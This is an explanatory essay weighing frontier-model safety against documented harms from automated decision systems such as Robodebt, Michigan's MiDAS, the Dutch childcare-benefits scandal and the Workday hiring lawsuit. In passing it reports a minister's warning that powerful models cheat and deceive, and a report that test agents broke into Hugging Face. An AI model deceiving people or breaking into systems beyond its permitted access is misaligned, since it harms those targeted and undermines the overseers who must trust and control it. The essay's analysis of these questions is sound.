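# Frontier models or automated decision systems: where AI safety work should focus, and how the definition of AI decides

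## What are automated decision systems and frontier models, and what is in dispute?

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person, whatever technique it uses. Welfare agencies use these systems to calculate payments and choose which claimants to investigate, and employers use them to filter job applicants. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known examples are the successive models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. People who work on the dangers of AI disagree about which of the two deserves more attention, money and law. They disagree partly about facts and partly about priorities, but much of the dispute arises because they use "AI" and "AI safety" to mean different things.

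### A debt calculator and an agent

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a very simple automated decision system to bill welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. The software compared the income a person had reported to the welfare agency with the income on their tax records. Where the two differed, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year and treated the average as the person's earnings in each fortnight, as an Austaxpolicy article explains. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The Australian financial year starts in July and has 26 fortnights, so the system would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim and find an overpayment where there was none. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the method inaccurate and unlawful.

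The calculator did not learn from data. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid" and stayed the same until a person changed it.

A coding agent works differently. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human supervision. A programmer describes a software fault in ordinary English, and the general-purpose model inside the agent reads the program's files, writes a correction, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Nobody wrote those steps beforehand, and the same model could also draft a letter or translate a contract. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person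 about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It added that the leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

The calculator and the agent also go wrong in different ways. Robodebt's software followed a faulty rule as written, whereas an agent can do something that nobody wrote or wanted. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, warned in July 2026 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way".

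### From written rules to general-purpose models

Software can make decisions about people in several ways. A rules-based system applies instructions that people wrote in full. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, gives the example of a program that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation. According to the paper, most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government is of this relatively simple kind.

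A scoring model turns data about a person into a number, which an organisation then uses to rank, flag or refuse. In a basic version the developer takes past cases whose outcomes are on record and fits a weight to each recorded fact. A new person's score is then

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the person (months of rent arrears, say, or number of children) and each w is the weight that past cases gave to that fact. An agency might investigate everyone whose score passes a cut-off. People still choose the facts and the cut-off, but the weights come from the data. More elaborate machine learning replaces the sum with a function that is much harder to read. France's social security agency uses a risk score to pick households for audit, according to Lawfare's *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About*, an article from a member of the campaign group Human Rights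 Watch.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that algorithms that learn from data behave less predictably than those that people program, and that they tend to inherit the data's biases. It adds that written rules can also be biased, since Robodebt's rules came from a political culture that saw welfare recipients as potential cheats.

A general-purpose model can do this work too, for example when an official gives it a claimant's file and asks for a summary or a recommendation. So "automated decision system" refers to a use, and any of these techniques can serve it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists possible techniques ranging from rules and regression to neural networks and generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). The directive covers software that makes or assists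 an administrative decision, so it applies when an official uses generative AI to summarise an applicant's file for the officer who will rule on eligibility, but not when a colleague uses the same model to summarise a news article for the team.

"Frontier model", by contrast, refers to a level of capability and leaves the use open. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places the frontier at "highly capable general-purpose AI models". That line moves. A model that stood at the frontier in 2023 has since fallen behind it without changing at all, whereas a benefits calculator remains an automated decision system for as long as an agency runs it. (Laws need something firmer, and usually draw the line by the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, or both.)

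Because one term concerns use and the other capability, a system can be either, both or neither:

| System | Technique | Automated decision system? | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt calculator | Written rules | Yes | No |
| Fraud-risk score for benefit claimants | Scoring model | Yes | No |
| Coding agent built on a leading model | General-purpose model | No | Yes |
| Leading model that summarises claimants' files for an officer | General-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
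| Email spam filter | Rules or machine learning | No | No |

### The narrow and the broad sense of "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the clearest statement of the broad sense of "AI safety". Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on racial bias, privacy and AI-assisted terrorism therefore all belongs to the same field.

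This definition is broad, but its limits matter for automated decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude from the field some work on power and legitimacy, as well as work that seeks justice for people a system has already harmed. Helping a refused applicant understand and challenge the refusal may also fall outside the field, since it need not reduce future harm. The definition also covers only *AI systems*, so someone can accept it in full and still deny that a debt calculator has anything to do with AI safety, by arguing that the calculator is not AI.

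In the narrow sense, AI safety covers work on misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk from highly capable models. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts research papers by topic, adopts a definition like this because it is now the dominant one in frontier developers' safety frameworks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a still narrower version, the Catastrophic Conception, in which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. The restriction to future systems is already out of date, since Bengio and colleagues report that some frontier risks are now materialising and have caused documented harms.

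Researchers who use the narrow sense usually have another name for the rest. In *Whose Safety?* "AI ethics" means research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which maps the two literatures, places the lack of recourse against automated decisions under ethics, while the safety papers concentrate on the technical behaviour of models, including robustness and resistance to attack. The earlier *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) divided the work differently, using "safety" for present-day matters such as self-driving cars hurting people and "existential safety" for threats to humanity's survival.

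Governments mix the two senses, sometimes within a month. In July 2026 Australian ministers used the broad sense when they published a list of "AI safety priorities" that included consumer protection and a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies. But Charlton called the country's new AI Safety Institute, which Weatherall discusses, "a national testing capability", and based his case for it on the behaviour of powerful models. Fraser (2026) asked in the headline of *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* whether the plan was coherent.

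### How the emphasis moved

Governments have used automated decision systems for longer than frontier models. Since 2001, Australian social security law has allowed officials to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Britain began to roll out Universal Credit, a largely automated benefits system, in 2013, and Australia's Robodebt scheme followed in 2015. Over the same decade, researchers published a body of work on algorithmic bias and fairness. Concern about more advanced AI was also growing, well before the public had used a capable chatbot. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues with setting the early technical agenda of AI safety.

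ChatGPT's release in late 2022 drew public and political attention to general-purpose models. A year later, the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park with the stated aim of considering the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development" (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). The attending countries agreed a declaration that listed fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters governments needed to address, but singled out the frontier as a source of "particular safety risks".

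The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, among other topics. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel with a wider brief. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress.

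### Three questions that the debate runs together

Where harm is occurring now is a question of fact, and the evidence comes from court judgments, official inquiries, audits and incident reports. This evidence is uneven. A royal commission can reconstruct a benefits scheme in detail, while Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on scams and blackmail using AI-generated content remain limited.

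The best use of additional effort depends on what that effort would change, so the total of present harm may not settle the question. Suppose a million dollars of legal aid would reverse 200 wrongful benefit decisions, while the same amount spent on testing frontier models would have a probability p of preventing an accident that would hurt a million people equally badly. On average, the testing would help more people than the legal aid if p is above 1 in 5,000. The number of people hurt by wrongful decisions this year matters to this comparison only so far as it affects how many of them the money can reach. Nobody can measure p with anything close to that precision, which is one reason intelligent people continue to disagree.

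The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, an AlgorithmWatch article on the Bletchley summit, Marsh says that addressing existing harms to welfare claimants and migrants requires closer adherence to human rights rather than innovation. If he is right, a new research institute is a poor remedy for these harms, however large they are.

People have to choose what the word "AI" should cover, and a definition that suits a research field may suit a statute badly. After the Royal Commission reported, Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023) in Adelaide, insisted that Robodebt had used no AI, "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He was right about the technique. But according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI and turned to coded rules after Data61, the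 data science arm of the national science agency, warned that the data might not be good enough. With better data, a scheme with the same purpose might have counted as AI. Whether that difference should change the legal protection of the person who receives the bill is a separate question from whether van den Hengel used the word correctly.

Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. A person can hold that most present harm comes from older systems and that extra effort should nevertheless go to frontier models, because the worst outcomes there would be far larger or because fewer remedies exist. *ARCHES* took roughly this position in 2020. It accepted that the AI of the day posed no existential risk but did raise problems of safety and fairness, and still took existential safety as its subject. Someone else might think that frontier models already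 do more damage than the records show, and still prefer to fund benefits lawyers, whose methods have worked before. A third person might call Robodebt a grave harm, want much more done about schemes like it, and agree with van den Hengel that it was not AI. That person would look for a law on automated decisions and take little interest in the wording of an AI act.

The main camps start from different questions. Campaigners such as Lawfare's contributor from Human Rights Watch start with systems already in use and say that the preoccupation with generative AI overshadows them. Marsh is also in this camp, though he grants that governments should pay attention to speculative security risks. Those who put frontier models first start from how bad the outcome could be if people lose control of highly capable systems or turn them into weapons. A bridging camp, which includes Harding and Kirk-Giannini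 and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), thinks the division between safety and ethics does more harm than good and wants the two communities to work together. Some people who care chiefly about public administration want the rules to depend on the decision, whatever software is behind it. The *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform*, for example, urged the Australian government to adopt a framework for automated decisions that covers more than AI.

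## What harm have automated decision systems done, and through what mechanisms?

Automated decision systems have billed people for debts they did not owe, labelled honest claimants as fraudsters, cut disabled people's home care and ranked sick patients below healthier ones. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which courts, parliaments, official inquiries or outside researchers could examine the records. Of the five best-known systems, those in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas followed written rules, while the Dutch benefits office and an American health-care company used scoring models. Whether any of them legally counts as AI is a separate question. A more recent American lawsuit, against the software company Workday, is still in progress, and no court has yet decided whether the company's tools discriminate.

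### Robodebt: an assumption of steady pay

Robodebt's averaging produced only a suspicion of overpayment. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), if the averaged pay for a fortnight was higher than the pay a person had reported, the welfare agency invited them to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the agency demanded the money back.

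An illustrative case, with simplified benefit rules, shows how large the resulting debt could be. A man earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings, which he reports truthfully. His annual pay is A$15,600, so averaging credits him with A$600 in every fortnight. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The system then infers an overpayment of

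0.5 × (A$600 − A$150) = A$225

for each fortnight on benefit, or 13 × A$225 = A$2,925 in total. He owes nothing.

More generally, if Y is annual pay, f the amount a person may earn before the benefit falls, t the rate at which it falls, and n the number of fortnights on benefit without earnings, the false debt is

n × t × (Y/26 − f)

whenever the average exceeds f. Someone who works all year has n = 0, and someone who never works has Y = 0, so neither gets a bill. At a given wage, the debt is largest for people who split the year roughly in half between work and benefit. Averaging was therefore most wrong about people who moved in and out of work, which is a common reason for claiming benefits in the first place. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in which Peter Whiteford summarised his expert report to the royal commission, adds that students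 were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Published totals for the scheme differ, partly because they count different things. The most reliable come from the Federal Court. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. Some press reports mistakenly give A$1.76 billion, the amount demanded, as the amount recovered. The Prime Minister of Australia's media release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) instead counts reviews of people's records,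 about 1.15 million across the scheme's three phases. About four-fifths of those reviews came after the start of 2017, by which time, in the royal commission's judgement, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent.

In addition to the financial damage, the scheme caused at least three known suicides, according to the royal commission's findings reported in TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

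The agency could have kept wrong inferences from becoming wrong debts by checking them, but it left the checking to recipients. Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, said in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* that the system shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the agency to the recipient. The man in the example would have had to find payslips or bank statements for each fortnight. The royal commission, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, objected that the periods went back as long as five years and that nobody had warned recipients to keep such evidence. Disability or distress kept some people from answering the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency had markers on file to exclude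 or help vulnerable recipients, but staff applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Public criticism grew in late 2016, but in April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Members of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the agency kept applying it to everyone else. In late 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

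The government cancelled every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, and settled a class action in 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Justice Murphy (2021) approved that settlement, worth A$112 million on top of the refunds, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. Justice Beach's judgment of 23 June 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, dealt with setting aside the first settlement and approving the new one, and its catchwords describe the scheme as a "fiasco in public administration".

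There has been less personal accountability. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither person to prosecutors because their key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

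### Michigan: the same assumption, with an accusation of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt. In October 2013 it switched on MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, taking the claimants' allegations as true, described how the software could spread a worker's pay evenly over a period when the person had worked for only part of it. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden earnings.

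MiDAS added a finding about the claimant's intent. When it detected a mismatch, it generated a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply. The agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefits ended, and the system treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Michigan law then allowed the state to reclaim the benefit and add a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

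The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS had made 40,195 of the findings without human involvement, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The gap suggests that human involvement helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, the human check gave little protection, since a 44 per cent error rate would be indefensible even in a fully manual process.

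Claimants' lawyers exposed the problem, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015. It repaid about $21 million after its review. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to settle for $20 million later that year, nine years after MiDAS began.

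### The Netherlands: a risk score and an all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office pays childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that officials got no explanation of why a file had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the office had used applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

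The score influenced which parents officials looked at, but not how much they demanded, and those demands ruined people. For years the office took back the whole year's allowance from parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill. Suppose a family has a bill of €10,000, receives €8,000 in allowance, and can document only €1,700 of its own €2,000 share. Because €300 is undocumented, the family must repay all €8,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. The office often refused payment plans to parents it judged, on thin grounds, to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

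The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in a 2017 report, and a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the case. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so a parent who appealed before then would have lost even with a good lawyer. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers and the tax authority. It also blamed parliament for passing a law with no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned the following month.

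Nobody has a final count of the victims, because parents have to apply and the authorities assess each application. Early official estimates were about 26,000 parents, and later reports often give about 35,000 families. The later figure is a running total of recognised cases and gives little indication of how many the scoring model had picked out. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000 and can claim more for further losses. Assessing those larger claims has taken years longer than the government first promised.

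### Arkansas: a formula that nobody could explain

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care a disabled person in Arkansas would receive under a programme of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state then replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm. An assessor asked each person a long list of questions, and the software used about 60 of the answers to assign them to one of a fixed set of categories, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved (Colin Lecher, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, The Verge, 2018).

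The system had two kinds of fault. The first was error by the software vendor, which had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, mostly lowering people's hours, and had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. These errors came to light only after Legal Aid of Arkansas went to court and lawyers could question the people responsible. The second fault was in the design and would have remained even if the code had been correct. The algorithm was designed to divide a limited quantity of care among people according to broad categories, so a small difference in one answer could reduce a person's care by several hours a day. The nurse who could see the consequences no longer had authority to change the result.

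Thousands of people went through the new assessment, and many of them lost hours of care. They could formally appeal, but they could not contest the number of hours without knowing how the state had calculated it, and the assessors could not explain the calculation. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that protected the people who had sued. A judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment before adopting it. The decision did not require the state to return to nurses' discretion, and in 2019 Arkansas introduced a different assessment that also sorts people by their answers.

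### The health-risk score: cost in place of need

The fifth case concerns commercial scoring models that American hospitals and insurers use to find patients who would benefit from extra help with complex illnesses, such as more nursing attention and earlier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined one such model's scores together with the patients' medical and spending records, a combination outsiders rarely get. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for the extra help if their scores were in the top 3 per cent.

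At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Around the cut-off for automatic identification, they had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses (4.8 conditions against 3.8). The developers had left race out of the model, but the disparity arose because they had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Cost is a poor proxy for need wherever some patients get less care than others for the same illness. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical spending than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that include worse access to care. The model predicted cost accurately for both groups, and therefore ranked Black patients too low.

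Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap would have raised the Black share of the automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They say hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. That figure measures exposure, and nobody knows how many patients went without help that would have made a difference to them. Patients the score passed over would have had little reason to suspect it existed.

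A technical repair also achieved more in this case than in the others. Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own national data. Together they worked on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. The repair changed only future rankings, so it did not help the patients whom the earlier version had ranked too low.

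### Which failures lay in the software?

Five mechanisms account for most of the harm in these cases, and they do not all belong to the software.

| Mechanism | How it does harm | Clearest cases | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption at scale | One mistake repeats in every file that fits the rule | Robodebt, MiDAS | In the policy, which the code followed faithfully |
| Bad proxy | The model measures something close to the quantity that matters, and the gap falls on one group | Health-risk score | In the design of the model |
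| Reversed burden of proof | Missing evidence or silence turns into a debt or a finding of fraud | Robodebt, MiDAS, Dutch allowances | In law and policy |
| Removal of human checks | Nobody with authority looks at the case before the agency acts | MiDAS, Robodebt, Arkansas | In the institution, though software made it cheap |
| No usable appeal | People cannot learn the reasons, or win their own case without changing the practice | Arkansas, Dutch allowances, Robodebt | In the institution and the courts |

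These cases give considerable support to critics of the phrase "algorithmic harm". RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the economist Nataliya Ilyushina, who says of Robodebt that "it is not the machine that failed" but people's judgement about what the machine could do. She is right on the narrow point that the machine did not fail, since it divided correctly. Better code would have produced the same unlawful debts faster, and a clerk following the same instruction by hand would have sent the man in the example the same bill for A$2,925. Clerks could also have applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule without a computer.

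The royal commission nevertheless put some of the blame on automation, calling "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The strongest reason to agree is that automation let the agency pursue far more cases. When officers had to investigate each discrepancy themselves, the agency could pursue only a limited number, and an officer who rang an employer might have discovered that the person had lost the job. Press reports from the scheme's first expansion put the number of interventions at roughly 20,000 a year before automation and up to 20,000 a week after it. The software did not introduce the error in Robodebt, but it removed the practical limit on how often the agency could make it, so the policy did far more damage than it would have done under manual investigation.

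One way to divide the blame is to ask whether a competent programmer, given the same instructions, could have prevented the harm. In the health-risk case the programmer largely could have, since a better prediction target removed most of the measured bias. In Arkansas a careful programmer would have avoided the mistakes over cerebral palsy and diabetes, but not the cuts that the categories were meant to produce. In the Netherlands the programmer could have left nationality out of the model, but the families whom officials selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. In Robodebt the programmer could have done almost nothing except refuse the job. MiDAS falls somewhere between, because the designers could have routed mismatches to an investigator, but the agency wanted findings without investigators.

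The right remedy depends on how the harm happened. Testing for bias would have caught the problem with the health-risk score and probably the Dutch nationality factor. It would have been almost no help with Robodebt, where the question was whether the law permitted the calculation at all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore aimed most of its recommendations at the public service, including legal advice attached to budget proposals, publication of important tribunal decisions, and a duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman. Only two recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. One asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and business rules open to independent experts. The other asked it to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. The government accepted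 all the recommendations at least in principle in 2023, and in July 2026 the framework was still on its list of priorities.

Human checks are an uncertain remedy, because most of these systems already involved people. Dutch officials examined the high-scoring files, Arkansas assessors visited people at home, and Michigan staff took part in more than 22,000 fraud findings. These staff lacked an explanation of the output, the authority to overrule it, or the time to look properly. Appeals are an uncertain remedy too, because Robodebt recipients who reached the tribunal could win, but the agency did not treat a loss as a reason to stop. APRA's summary quotes the royal commissioner's dismay that four oversight bodies did not hinder the scheme.

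### Mobley v. Workday: a dispute without a finding

The cases above come from public programmes or, in the health study, from a hospital that gave researchers its data. Private employers rarely open their records, and the parties in the leading American case about hiring software are still arguing over who may sue together.

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that use Workday's platform, and all of them turned him down. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Other applicants have since joined him, and the proposed classes now also cover sex discrimination. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job ad and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application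 fits a job, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a new opening.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. To win on age, they must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain the plaintiffs' theory in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. According to that theory, the tools learn from historical hiring data and apply a common screening logic across employers, so they give low rankings to the kinds of applicants employers disfavored in the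 past. Workday denies this and says that its tools consider only job qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

Lin's best-known ruling, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. The test at that stage is close to plausibility, and passing it only allows the notices to go out, so the ruling is not a finding against Workday. Lin did reject Workday's argument that its software does not "recommend" anyone, because the company's own description had the tool assessing how far an applicant's skills matched the role. She did not decide whether the tools disadvantage older applicants, which she called the "critical issue".

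On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to proceed but dismissed some others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026). She also revived a disability claim from a woman with asthma and a history of cancer. HR Dive reports that the amended complaint linked the woman's rejections to screening based on patterns of medical leave and recovery. In early July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify nationwide classes.

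Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the classes, which the company says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The other asks the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. The company also says that customers choose whether to switch the features on and that most have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French translation of a Reuters report.

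Two of Workday's arguments concern the substance of the case. The company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged in the lawsuit contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the age claim so far lacks the statistics it needs. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because most applications to most employers end that way. The informative comparison, which neither side's published arguments include, would be between the rates at which older and younger applicants advance with the features on and with them off.

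It is disputed who was scored, and a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether a recruiter read the application, a feature ranked it low or the vacancy had already gone. Robodebt recipients at least got a letter stating a sum. Experts cited in the Reuters report say such lawsuits may be rare partly because applicants are unaware of the software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to sue one at a time, which the plaintiffs call unrealistic because of the expense (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Even if the plaintiffs win, they will still have to prove that the tools put anyone at a disadvantage.

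## Why start the analysis of harm with systems already in use?

Campaigners and researchers who want to start with systems already in use give four main reasons. Investigators can work out what caused the harm, because there are already victims, files and court findings to examine. Whether a system is safe depends on where and how people use it, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Institutions that misused older software are likely to misuse newer models in the same ways. And administrative, discrimination and consumer law already offer remedies. Each reason faces a serious objection. Together, the four reasons make a good case for starting the analysis with these systems, but a weaker one for doing less about frontier models.

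### What the critics want

The people who give these reasons disagree about what should happen to frontier work. Kasirzadeh (2025), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wants to broaden it. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, she accepts research on unlikely catastrophes but wants policy to emphasize risks that engineers can already measure and reduce. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk, which suggests the field was already broader than its public image. The review probably understates the amount of research on catastrophic risk because it leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much of that research appears.

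AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin and Zurich, would rank speculative risks below present harms. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They object most to calculations that multiply a guessed probability of extinction by a huge number of future lives, because no violation of a living person's rights could outweigh the result. The Human Rights Watch contributor to Lawfare also puts present harms first, and wants outright bans on some uses.

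Other critics reject the premises of frontier work. The Oxford professors Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) wrote in *No need to wait for the future* that the world was not on a path to machines that surpass human intelligence, and that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from real dangers such as bias and misinformation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (October 2026) argue in *AI’s existential crisis* that a promised boost to the economy is not enough reason for the public to sustain AI companies, now that the companies themselves warn of existential risks. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that critics should attack its framing instead of debating probabilities. Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*,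 treating talk of future risk as a way for companies to fend off regulation.

Rejecting the premises is the riskiest of these positions, because it makes the case depend on a forecast about technology. Suspicion of the companies proves little, since a company can have a selfish motive for giving a true warning. The case for starting with systems in use depends on neither, so someone who expects far more capable AI within a few years can still accept it.

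### Harm with a paper trail

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on errors in face recognition, made the argument from evidence bluntly in 2023. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* reproduces a passage in which she wrote that systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical sentient ones "because they are real". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna similarly argued in Scientific American that the real threat lies in existing dangers such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. These arguments do not show that existing dangers are greater, because a danger that has not yet materialised can still be the greater one. Few people would rank nuclear war below road accidents just because road accidents happen every day.

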